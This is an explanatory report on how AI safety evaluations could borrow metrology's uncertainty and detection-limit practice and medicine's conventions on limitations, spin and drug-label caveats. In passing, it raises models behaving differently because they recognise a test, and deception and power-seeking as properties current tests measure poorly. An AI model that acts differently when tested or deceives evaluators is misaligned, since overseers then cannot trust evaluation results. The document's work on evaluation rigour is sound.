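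The last step is to multiply the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually between 2 and 3. This gives an expanded uncertainty, a range that should cover most of the values the measured quantity could reasonably have. A factor of 2 gives about 95% coverage if the errors roughly follow a normal distribution. The voltage is therefore 0.928571 volts, plus or minus 0.000030, with a coverage factor of 2.

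This method includes judgement in the total uncertainty on the same terms as statistics. If an AI evaluator calculates an interval from sampling error alone and mentions a possible scoring bias only in the text, the interval omits the Type B component. JCGM points out that judgement can be as reliable as statistics from a few readings, since a standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24%. The full report should list every component and how the laboratory evaluated it, in enough detail for someone else to update the result when new information arrives.

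### Non-claims in laboratory reports

Laboratories also follow conventions that amount to non-claims. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires each report to state that the results relate only to the items tested, calibrated or sampled. For example, finding no salmonella in one jar of peanut butter does not show that the factory's other jars are free of it. The AI equivalent would be a statement that the results relate only to the model version tested, with the harness and safeguards used. The ISO statement is easy to include and identical on every certificate, so critics can call it boilerplate. It also leaves readers to work out how the untested items might differ.

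Chemists have a more informative convention for null results. In a 1968 paper in *Analytical Chemistry*, Lloyd Currie of the US National Bureau of Standards applied the definitions of "detection limit" then in use to one hypothetical radioactivity measurement, and the results spanned nearly three orders of magnitude. Currie replaced them with separate levels for different questions. The critical level is the reading above which an analyst may report a detection. The detection limit, which is higher, is the true amount that the procedure will reliably detect.

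Suppose a blank sample gives about 100 counts on a radiation detector, and the analyst accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. For a sample measured alongside a blank, Currie's formulas put the critical level at 2.33√100, or about 23 counts above the blank, and the detection limit at 2.71 + 4.65√100, or about 49. A source with a true strength of 23 counts would escape detection half the time. So if the sample reads 10 counts above the blank, the analyst reports that the laboratory did not detect any radioactivity and gives the detection limit, but does not report that radioactivity is absent.

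An AI evaluator can do the same by stating how large an effect the test would probably have found. The upper bound for zero failures serves a similar purpose, but it is calculated after the test, while a detection limit describes the procedure beforehand. By Currie's 95% standard, even a tripling of the odds of success was below the detection limit of the biology trial with 153 novices. Chemists can check a detection limit by adding a known amount of the substance to a clean sample, but AI evaluators seldom report the equivalent test on a model known to be dangerous.

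Uncertainty can also make it unclear whether a result close to a limit passes. Suppose the law allows 10 micrograms of a contaminant per litre of water, and a laboratory measures 9.4 with an expanded uncertainty of 1. The true value could well be above the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 therefore requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state its decision rule, which sets out how it takes uncertainty into account. The laboratory must also agree the rule with the customer beforehand, unless the specification already contains one.

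Under simple acceptance, 9.4 passes. A more cautious laboratory subtracts a margin, the guard band, from the limit and passes only results below the reduced figure. With a guard band of 1, the reduced figure is 9 and the water fails. JCGM 106, the JCGM's 2012 guide to conformity assessment, sets out the theory behind both rules, and ILAC-G8, from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, gives practical advice. According to ILAC-G8, the risk of accepting a bad item can reach 50% under simple acceptance but stays below 2.5% with a guard band equal to the 95% expanded uncertainty. Laboratories may also report a "conditional pass" for results inside the band.

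The same reasoning applies to a limit on harmful outputs. Suppose a regulator allows a rate of 1%, and an evaluator finds 3 harmful outputs in 500. The observed rate is 0.6%, so the system passes under simple acceptance. But the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.5%, so the system fails under a rule that requires this bound to be below 1%. With 500 outputs, that rule allows at most one harmful output, while simple acceptance allows five. The table shows how often systems with different true rates would pass, assuming independent outputs.

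| True rate of harmful outputs | Passes simple acceptance (5 or fewer in 500) | Passes the cautious rule (1 or none in 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | almost 100% | 91% |
| 0.5% | 96% | 29% |
| 1% | 62% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 24% | 0.5% |

As in tests for an absent capability, the cautious rule fails most systems whose true rate of harmful outputs is half the permitted rate. More testing helps, since 12 harmful outputs in 2,000 give the same observed rate of 0.6% but an upper bound of 0.97%, so the system passes.

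Metrology does not determine which rule to use. Police who fine only drivers whose measured speed exceeds the limit by some margin put the guard band on the other side of the limit, which gives the driver the benefit of the doubt. Someone has to decide whether a developer should get it too. As in laboratory practice, the rule should be set before the result is known, because a developer who sees 3 in 500 first can pick whichever rule gives the preferred verdict.

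### How well stated uncertainties have held up

Physicists can test whether their stated uncertainties are accurate because they measure the same constants repeatedly with better instruments. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old published values with later, much more precise ones. They counted how often the later value fell outside the old 98% interval, which should happen 2% of the time. For 306 estimates of particle properties, it happened 7% of the time. For seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

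A careful measurement can still be wrong by more than its stated uncertainty. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, describe how Alfred Cornu measured the speed of light by sending a beam through the gaps of a spinning cogwheel to a distant mirror and back. Cornu's 1876 report has 300 pages, 75 of them on sources of error in the method. The result was 300,400 kilometres per second, plus or minus 300. The modern value is 299,792.458, so the error was about twice the stated uncertainty. Cornu did not combine the errors as the GUM requires. Instead, Cornu took the 300 from the 0.1% precision he had aimed for from the start, and argued that each source of error was small enough to be consistent with it. Combining the known errors might have widened the range, but it could not have accounted for an error that Cornu had not thought of.

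Later studies found the same pattern in other data. Shlyakhter (1994) examined successive measurements of physical quantities, as well as forecasts of national populations and the US energy sector. Large errors were so common that an exponential distribution, which makes extreme values much more likely than a normal distribution does, fit them better. *Not Normal* (2016) covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from medicine and particle physics to comparisons between chemistry laboratories. Disagreements of five standard deviations occurred up to 100,000 times more often than a normal distribution predicts.

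The GUM notes that an unrecognised systematic effect cannot be included in the calculation of uncertainty, though it still contributes to the error, and that the uncertainty is not intended to cover blunders in recording or analysing data. An expanded uncertainty therefore covers only errors the laboratory has identified. Taking more readings reduces the Type A component but does not change the unidentified errors, so the stated range can narrow without becoming more trustworthy.

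One remedy is to widen the range. Shlyakhter suggests using the record of past errors to hedge against unsuspected ones, and particle physicists take a discovery seriously only when the result is five standard deviations from what they would expect without it. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) asks whether evaluators of uncertainty should favour safety over precision, since physicists use the figures both to compare results and to combine them. JCGM warns against confusing an uncertainty with a safety limit. That seems right for AI reports too, because an interval with a hidden safety margin is difficult for anyone else to use, whereas an evaluator can give a realistic interval and put the caution in the decision rule. A margin based on past errors also needs a record of them, and AI evaluators have no long series of old estimates to compare with better ones, because the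 model has usually changed by the time a better test exists.

### Applying the method to AI tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to apply this discipline to AI benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two measurands that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model performs on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would perform on all the similar questions that might have been in the set.

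Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its generalized accuracy is about 74% to 89%. The interval for its benchmark accuracy depends on how much its correctness on each question varies between runs, which cannot be determined from a single run. If the model would always get the same 83 questions right and the same 17 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. If it has an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, another run could easily give 79 or 87, and the interval for benchmark accuracy is also about 74% to 89%.

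The difference determines which kind of extra testing is worth paying for. With n questions and r attempts at each, the variance of the score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

B/n + W/(nr)

where B is the variation in difficulty between questions and W is the model's inconsistency on the same question. For benchmark accuracy only the second term counts. Asking all 100 questions ten times would cut the standard error for generalized accuracy from 3.8 percentage points to 1.2 if all the variation were inconsistency. If all of it were between questions, the standard error would stay at 3.8, and only new questions would help.

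Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of questions, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both. The models were more consistent on each table problem than on each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table problem to the next. An evaluator would therefore learn relatively more from adding new table problems and from repeating the same logic questions.

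Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks and recommend a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In many cases it gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging does. It requires more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them against the data. For some pairs of AI models, the difference in benchmark accuracy was statistically significant but the difference in generalized accuracy was not. A developer who reports only that one model beat another doesn't tell readers which of these differences the evidence supports.

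Generalized accuracy still has a loosely specified measurand, because "similar questions" is vague. Benchmark authors usually write or collect their questions rather than draw them at random from a defined population. The interval of 74% to 89% is correct for a population from which the 100 questions would be a random sample, but nobody can say exactly which population that is. For a test of harmful requests, nobody can draw a sample from the obvious candidates, such as all requests that malicious users will send.

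Sampling is also only one source of error. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) observes that even recent efforts to add confidence intervals to AI tests mostly account for sampling error alone. Many safety tests use a second AI model as a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful, and changing the judge or the wording of its instructions may change the verdict. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this on 141 answers that four models gave to hazardous prompts. Three judge models classified every answer under five wordings and three randomness settings, eight times each, for a total of about $12.

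The judges agreed on most answers, since 94% of the verdicts were "safe". But disagreement about which answers were unsafe accounted for 44% of all the variance, against 4% for the wording. (The 44% rises to 87% under a common alternative statistical model.) The usual intervals, which ignore the choice of judge and wording, covered the true value 80% of the time, compared with 93% for Messing's. Testing more answers does not fix this undercoverage, because a judge's biases affect every answer it scores. Messing's remedy, which is close to the GUM's, is to run a small pilot, estimate each source of variation, and include them all in the interval. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass.

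The wider interval is an improvement, and it is cheap enough that evaluators have little excuse for leaving it out. But it still accounts only for listed errors. Messing's safety items have no answer key, so even the wider interval describes the average score a panel of judge models would give, and the judges could all make the same mistake.

### Safety properties without a defined measurand

The GUM deals mainly with well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value. Some quantities in AI testing can come close to that. For example, an evaluator could specify the proportion of answers that a named judge labels harmful under a published scoring guide, when a given model version, harness and settings are used to answer prompts drawn at random from a given collection. This proportion is well defined in the same way as the length of a steel bar at a stated temperature, so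 all of the GUM applies to it.

Few readers of a safety report care about that quantity for its own sake. They want to know whether the model is harmful, deceptive or inclined to seek power, and these words have no agreed specification. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks indirectly measure abstract properties that have no definite metric. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks depend on value judgements and context in a way that tests of factual knowledge need not. For example, the same explanation of how a poison works may be harmless in a pharmacology course and harmful in a message to someone planning a murder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names deception and power-seeking as properties that current tests measure poorly, and describes metrology for AI risk as a recent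 development.

Many useful measurands are defined only by a procedure. Engineers measure the hardness of steel on the Rockwell scale by pressing a point into it with a set force and recording the depth of the dent, and the GUM works through the uncertainty of such a measurement. A benchmark score could be defined by its procedure in the same way. However, engineers trust Rockwell numbers because long experience has taught them how steel of a given hardness wears and cuts, and nobody has comparable experience connecting a score on a test of deception with what a model later does in use.

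Even for simple harms, the choice of measurand can change the picture. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, propose multiplying the share of harmful prompts that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of prompts for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, those categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The formula then gives about 1 failure in 91,000 requests for self-harm and 1 in 111 for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content than its own formula yields.)

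Neither comparison measures harm, since one bad answer to a suicidal user may do more harm than hundreds of obscene stories. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark requests. Yu and colleagues recommend that evaluators write "observed frequency" instead of "probability" for what they count. They also note that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

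Metrologists disagree about what uncertainty is when the quantity being measured has no unique value. The GUM defines uncertainty as a parameter, such as a standard deviation. An official introduction to the GUM published in 2023 defines it as the doubt about the true value that remains after a measurement. Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *What is measurement uncertainty?*, object that the new definition assumes a single true value, which most everyday quantities lack. If they are right, the problem is worse for harmfulness. Two evaluators could report harmful-output rates of 1% to 2% and 5% to 7% for the same model without either making an error, because they defined "harmful" differently, and a reader could not tell this from the intervals.

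A numerical uncertainty leaves some matters for the evaluator to explain in words, such as how well the measured quantity represents the one readers care about, and whether the model might have behaved differently because it recognised the test. Beauchemin and Staley argue that such an account can be scientifically useful even without a number. Hippolyte Fizeau published his 1849 cogwheel measurement of the speed of light without a stated uncertainty. But he reported that his results stayed consistent when he varied the size of the aperture, the distance to the mirror, the brightness of the light and the speed of the wheel, so other physicists could judge what the measurement was good for. Beauchemin and Staley accept that a number allows finer distinctions between rival hypotheses. Their argument does not support a bare list of caveats, because Fizeau's account was useful because it described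 checks he had actually carried out.

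## Surveys of limitations and spin in medical papers

Since at least 1991, medical editors have told authors in their joint submission rules to discuss the limitations of their findings as well as the implications. *Frequency of limitations statements in original research articles*, a 2024 plan for a survey of American journals, recounts this history. Other researchers have already counted how often authors comply and checked whether the limitations they state change their conclusions.

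### What medicine asks authors to write

The CONSORT and STROBE checklists set out what a good report contains. CONSORT covers randomised trials, which assign treatments at random. STROBE covers observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning treatments.

*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every trial report should include. Item 29 is an interpretation "consistent with results, balancing benefits and harms", which also considers other relevant evidence. Item 30 is the trial's limitations, which should cover possible bias, imprecision, generalisability (whether the result would hold for other patients and settings) and, where relevant, the number of analyses. Generalisability had its own item until the 2025 revision.

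The companion document, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, warns against over-optimistic discussion sections and against reading a non-significant result as equivalence, the error described earlier for uplift studies. It also gives two examples of good practice for item 30. In the first, a trial in patients with coronary artery disease, the authors list as a limitation that 85% of their patients were men, but leave readers to work out whether the result holds for women. In the second, a trial of surgery for knee ligament injuries, the authors report that some patients assigned to surgery never had it, and add that the true benefit of surgery could be somewhat greater than their analysis suggests. This tells readers which way to adjust the result. The first example would become a non-claim if it also said that the trial does not establish the effect in women, but item 30 does not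 require this.

STROBE is more demanding on this point. In *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement*, von Elm, Altman and colleagues (2007) set out a 22-item checklist. Authors are to discuss the "direction and magnitude of any potential bias" as well as its sources (item 19), give "a cautious overall interpretation" (item 20), and discuss generalisability (item 21). von Elm and colleagues hoped the checklist might temper over-enthusiastic reporting in journals and the press. They also saw the risk of boilerplate, and did not want editors to have manuscripts "STROBEd" into a uniform style.

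### How often authors acknowledge limitations

Ioannidis (2007), in *Limitations are not properly acknowledged in the scientific literature*, searched the full text of 400 articles, the first 50 that each of eight journals published in 2005. Six of the journals were the most-cited research journals, and two were new open-access journals. Only 67 articles (17%) used any word for a limitation of the work itself, but 289 (72%) used "important" or a related word. Of the 25 most-cited journals, one encouraged authors to discuss limitations.

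A closer reading found more limitations than a word search, which misses weaknesses that authors describe in other terms. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* (ter Riet, Chesley and colleagues, 2013) covers 300 medical papers from 2007, ten from each of 30 journals, each assessed independently by two reviewers. Authors acknowledged at least one limitation in 219 of the papers (73%), with a median of three. Only 16 papers (5%) mentioned a limitation in the abstract, which is the only part many readers read.

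The reviewers also judged whether authors had tempered their conclusions because of the limitations. In 183 of the 219 papers that mentioned limitations (84%), the authors had not. Authors therefore both mentioned a limitation and tempered their conclusions in only 36 of the 300 papers (12%). Authors in general medical journals were more likely to mention limitations than those in specialty journals, but no more likely to temper their conclusions.

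The 84% figure shows that authors often write a limitations paragraph without restraining their conclusions. It is not an error rate, because it does not separate papers whose conclusions were too strong from those whose limitations were too small to matter or whose conclusions were already modest.

ter Riet and colleagues also used software to score expressions of uncertainty, such as "may" and "suggest", in 284 of the papers. Papers with industry support scored 2.66 per 100 words and the others 3.54. After the team allowed for the journal, the type and size of study and the strength of the result, a difference of 0.53 remained (95% interval 0.06 to 1.00). Industry-supported papers also acknowledged 0.65 fewer limitations on average. The software cannot tell whether a particular hedge was warranted, and the team rated study quality only as good or less than good, so better-run studies could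 explain part of the gap.

In *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012) drew on both surveys, the second in an early version, and concluded that few authors explain how a limitation might have affected their findings. This commentary is not independent evidence, because some of the surveys' researchers also wrote it. It may also overstate one result. Ioannidis wrote that four articles used the word "limitation" in the abstract and that "none" referred to limitations that materially affected the conclusions. He could have meant none of those four, but Puhan and colleagues applied "none" to all 400 articles.

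Puhan and colleagues advise authors to state the one or two main limitations in the abstract. In the discussion, they want authors to give the likely direction and size of each bias and explain their reasoning, so that readers can disagree. For example, a measurement error that affects all groups equally usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, so it is a poor reason to doubt that a reported effect exists. Authors are often best placed to judge such biases because they ran the study. But Puhan and colleagues suspect that many authors fear rejection if they are too candid, and they urge editors to treat a missing discussion of limitations as a fault in the manuscript.

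### Spin in trials that missed their main result

Authors can disclose every number and still draw a conclusion the numbers do not support. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) studied trials that found no statistically significant difference in the primary outcome, the result the trial was mainly designed to test. It defined spin as any reporting strategy, whatever the motive, that presents the treatment as beneficial anyway or distracts readers from the nonsignificant result. Identifying spin therefore did not require guessing whether authors meant to mislead.

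A survey of 616 reports of randomised trials published in December 2006 identified 72 with a clear, non-significant primary outcome. Two readers appraised each of the 72 using a standard form.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Abstract, results | 27 (38%) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 (58%) |
| Main text, results | 21 (29%) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 (43%) |
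| Main text, conclusions | 36 (50%) |

Spin was most common in the conclusions of the abstracts, and 17 of the 72 abstracts had conclusions that discussed only the treatment's effectiveness. In a different sample, ter Riet and colleagues found almost no limitations stated in abstracts.

Some authors emphasised a different comparison that did reach significance, such as a secondary outcome or a subgroup of patients. Others treated the non-significant result as proof that two treatments work equally well, or claimed a benefit anyway. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) counts such techniques in 71 trials on myeloma, a blood cancer, and reports spin in 25 (35%). Optimistic language about unfavourable results, such as "encouraging" or "trend toward improvement", appeared in 20 trials, emphasis on secondary outcomes in 12, emphasis on subgroups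 in 6 and unsupported claims of equivalence in 5. Eleven trials used more than one technique.

Spin remains common, but estimates of its frequency vary widely. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports that had measured spin and found rates from 9.7% in lung cancer studies to 100% in trials of implanted defibrillators. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (2025) found spin in the title or abstract of 35 of 66 allergy and immunology trials with non-significant outcomes (53%). *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) found it in 88.4% of 147 preliminary trials in hip and knee replacement. Such trials mainly test whether a full trial is practical, so almost any claim that the treatment works goes beyond the evidence.

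*Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a less laborious way to count spin. A language model flagged 44.6% of 663 psychiatric abstracts for possible or probable spin. On 60 abstracts already known to contain spin or not, the model caught every case but wrongly flagged about 9% of the abstracts without spin. If it made errors at the same rate on the full set, the true share would be about 39%. Newer abstracts were less likely to contain spin, although a study of endometriosis trials found that spin had increased over the past decade.

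These surveys differ in what they count as spin and where they look for it. Boutron and colleagues counted only favourable presentations of a non-significant primary outcome, whereas *Spin in dental publications* (2024) also includes playing down side effects and uncertainties. Some surveys cover the whole paper and others only the abstract. The gap between 35% in myeloma and 88% in joint replacement is therefore poor evidence that surgeons are less careful than cancer specialists.

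Other researchers also cite these figures without their qualifications. The paper on hip and knee trials reports that Boutron and colleagues found spin in 37.5% of abstracts and 23.6% of conclusions. The first figure counts only spin in the results part of the abstract, and the second counts only conclusions that discussed nothing but effectiveness. For conclusions as a whole, Boutron and colleagues found spin in 58% of those in abstracts and 50% of those in main texts. None of these surveys show whether spin changes what readers believe, which other researchers have tested in experiments.

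### Whether checklists improve reports

Journals that endorse CONSORT publish somewhat more complete trial reports than other journals. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. They compared journals on 27 measures: the 22 checklist items then in use, four sub-items on blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, but only five differences were significant at the strict 1% level the team had chosen.

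The largest of the five significant differences concerned allocation concealment, or preventing staff from foreseeing which treatment the next participant will receive. Reports in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to describe it adequately, and about 60% more likely to explain how the researchers had chosen the sample size or generated the random sequence. The other two significant differences were in the introduction and the total score. No item on interpretation or generalisability was among the five, so the review offers little support for the claim that endorsement makes authors more candid about what their results do not show. Hopewell and colleagues cite the 25 of 27 without mentioning that only five were significant, although they add that "a causal effect cannot be proven".

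Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may already have had stricter editors, more statisticians among their peer reviewers or more experienced authors, so their reports might have been more complete anyway. Comparing the same journal before and after endorsement removes fixed differences between journals, but reporting may have been improving everywhere, and a journal that adopts one new policy often adopts others. Endorsement was also a weak intervention, since recommending CONSORT in the instructions to authors was enough to count. The comparisons may therefore understate what a journal could achieve by enforcing the checklist. Three of the five reviewers led the development of CONSORT, an interest they declare.

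Later comparisons have the same weakness. *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (2024) compares trials of inulin-type fructans, a kind of dietary fibre, from before and after the 2010 version of CONSORT. Reporting improved significantly on 15 of 36 items. The odds that authors discussed limitations were 10.5 times higher in the later trials, but the 95% interval is 1.9 to 110, and other changes in nutrition research after 2010 could explain part of the increase.

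*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* (2016) avoids the problem with a randomised experiment at journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a completed checklist. Authors revising trial reports registered on a website, which randomly gave them either a checklist tailored to their trial or only a tool for drawing a flow diagram. The checklist group reported 51% of the relevant items and the other group 47%, which is not an important difference. A better checklist at the revision stage seems to do little by itself. The experiment did not test whether reporting improves when editors refuse to publish until authors have addressed every item.

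### Limitations of use on drug labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can go further than a journal's request for candour and require a particular sentence. The label of every American prescription drug has a section listing its approved uses. Bodie (2021) explains in *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* that these are the uses for which the manufacturer has given the FDA satisfactory evidence of safety and effectiveness. According to the FDA's *Indications and Usage Section of Labeling* (2018), a draft guide for manufacturers, the section can also carry "Limitations of Use". These are the closest thing in medicine to a formal non-claim.

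Section 201.57(c)(2) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) governs this part of the label. It lets the FDA require a statement that evidence is lacking that the drug is effective or safe for a certain use. The FDA may do so only if doctors commonly believe the drug works for that use or commonly prescribe it for that use. Most of the evidence must also show that the drug is ineffective or that its benefits do not generally outweigh its risks. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, contains a similar rule for older drugs that mentions only ineffectiveness.

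The condition about common belief or use closely matches the idea of a non-claim. The FDA only has to list what prescribers are likely to believe a drug does, not everything it has not been shown to do. The condition about the evidence narrows the rule, because the FDA can use this power only when the evidence counts against the drug. The required sentence then understates the case, since a lack of evidence that a drug works is weaker than evidence that it doesn't.

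Other limitations of use describe gaps in the evidence. Lovaza is a prescription fish-oil drug for adults with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Under "Limitations of Use", its label states that its effects on the risk of pancreatitis and on death and illness from cardiovascular disease have not been determined. Doctors worry about high triglycerides largely because of these diseases, so a reader could easily assume that a drug that lowers triglycerides also prevents the diseases. The triglyceride level is a proxy for the outcomes patients care about, as many AI test scores are for a risk.

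The FDA does not require a caveat for every group that a trial left out. If a trial enrolled adults within a certain age range, and nothing suggests that the drug would be unsafe or ineffective at other adult ages, the draft guide recommends approving it "in adults". The guide generally rejects extending approval from adults to children, who may metabolise drugs differently. Reviewers decide case by case whether there is a reason to expect a different result. An AI evaluator could likewise state non-claims only for untested conditions in which the model might plausibly behave differently.

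### What carries over to AI reports

Several of these practices would take AI developers little effort. The summary of a system card could name the main limitation, as Puhan and colleagues recommend for abstracts. Evaluators could state which way each limitation probably distorts the result, as the institutes that tested o1 did for their limited elicitation. Developers could also adopt two rules from drug labeling. Drug makers must revise a statement when new information makes it misleading, and no part of a label may imply a use that is missing from its list of approved uses.

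Other parts of the medical system are harder to copy. Boutron and colleagues could recognise spin because each trial in their sample had a clearly identified primary outcome. Under CONSORT, authors also give the trial's registration number, say where to find the protocol and analysis plan, and report any outcomes or analyses added later. A system card may report dozens of tests without marking any as primary. If its authors emphasise the reassuring ones, nobody can show that they have shifted attention away from the main result. Developers could fix this by naming the primary test and the decision rule in advance.

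Drug labels and AI system cards also differ in who controls the wording. A drug manufacturer must satisfy FDA reviewers about the evidence and usually needs the agency's permission to change the label. An AI developer typically chooses the tests, holds the data and writes the system card. Non-claims drafted by the developer alone would be more like the limitations paragraph of a medical paper than a drug label, and medical researchers mostly left their conclusions unchanged despite the limitations they reported.

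The frequencies of spin in medical papers do not carry over to AI safety evaluations, because the incentives differ. Researchers testing a treatment usually hope to find an effect, and spin compensates for not finding one. Developers testing for a dangerous capability hope to find nothing, so they are more likely to be tempted to overstate a null result. The closest technique in the myeloma survey is the unsupported claim of equivalence, which was one of the less common.

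Side-effect reporting is a better parallel, since a drug's manufacturer would also prefer to find none. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cautions that randomised trials cannot detect differences in rare harms, and tells authors to report every harm they systematically looked for, even if they found no cases. Trial reports have often disclosed less than this. A review of 133 reports from 2006 and 2007 in six general medical journals found that 89% mentioned adverse events, but 27% had no information on severe ones and 48% had none on patients who withdrew because of them. Researchers who later obtained and reanalysed the individual patient data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed.

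## Experiments on how readers respond to caveats

Chiu and colleagues reviewed 35 reports on spin in medical papers. Only two examined its effect on readers, and only one of those was a randomised experiment. Researchers have run other experiments on doctors, patients, news readers and shoppers, removing an overstatement in some and adding a caveat in others.

### Clinicians reading abstracts

Isabelle Boutron and others ran the experiment that Chiu and colleagues found, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (SPIIN, 2014). They collected published abstracts of cancer trials that had missed their primary outcome, chose ones with spin in the conclusion, and rewrote each without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, all with experience of running or reviewing research, to read one abstract, with or without spin. Readers rated from 0 to 10 whether the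 treatment would benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages as 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35.

Clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as 0.59 points less rigorous. As a group, they seem to have sensed a weakness and still thought better of the treatment. (The printed interval for this result, −1.13 to 0.05, does not fit its P value of 0.034, so the upper limit is probably a misprint for −0.05.)

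In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014) made two versions of each of 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment. Both versions had the same conclusion, but one had a limitations section, typically 27 words long, just before it. In one example, the limitations were that the studies were small, none was blinded and two had closed early. Another 300 clinicians each read one abstract, assigned at random. Their average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the section and 4.6 without, a difference of 0.2 (95% interval −0.4 to 0.7). Ratings of the benefit to patients were only 0.1 lower with the section (−0.4 to 0.7).

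The two trials do not establish that removing spin works while adding a caveat does not. Yavchitz and colleagues planned to detect a difference of one point, and their interval rules out a fall in confidence that large, but not a fall of 0.7, which is about what removing spin achieved. Readers in both trials answered almost the same question about benefit to patients. The two effects on that question differ by about 0.6 points (95% interval roughly −0.2 to 1.4).

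There are still good reasons to expect a difference. Removing spin changes the sentence that many readers take away from an abstract, whereas a limitations section leaves that sentence in place and readers must work out for themselves how much a small sample should weaken it. The clinicians in the caveat trial also had an average confidence below 5 even without the section, which left little room for it to fall. About half had written a systematic review, so they probably already knew the usual weaknesses.

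Readers can sometimes discount an overstated conclusion if the abstract gives them the main result. In a Japanese trial called DOCTOR, 567 primary care doctors read an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion. The researchers added the primary outcome to any overstated abstract that lacked it. Ratings of the treatment's benefit differed by only 0.07 points out of 10 (−0.28 to 0.42), and doctors rated the overstated conclusions 0.97 points less valid (0.59 to 1.36).

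Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019), in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts*, examined which doctors gave overstated conclusions a validity score below 5. Among doctors who had led clinical research, 67% gave such a score, compared with 49% of the others. But these doctors also gave scores below 5 to 50% of the sound conclusions, compared with 40% for the others. They were a little better at telling the two apart, and more sceptical of both. An experiment that measures only whether a caveat lowers confidence cannot show whether the caveat improved readers' judgement or made them more sceptical in general.

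### Patients and news readers

Patients may be easier to sway than clinicians. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, recruited 900 members of an American online patient community, mostly women over 50. Each participant was randomly assigned to read one news story about a drug, either in its original wording or in a version without spin, and then rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

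| Type of study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These effects are two to three times as large as the one in SPIIN, but besides removing spin, the researchers changed every headline and added cautions to the stories. Some of the cautions were close to non-claims. One was that without a comparison group it is impossible to know whether the treatment caused the improvement. Another was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for use in patients. The changes clearly worked together, but the trials cannot show how much the cautions contributed.

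*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) tested caveats on their own. In the first experiment, 83 people each read nine short stories, randomly assigned to three versions. Three stories had no caveat, three ended with a general sentence about the need for more research, and three added a specific reason for caution. Readers rated the researchers' confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by 13.6 points and the specific one by 18.9. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of roughly 9 to 18 and 14 to 23. Another 81 people rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats made no detectable difference.

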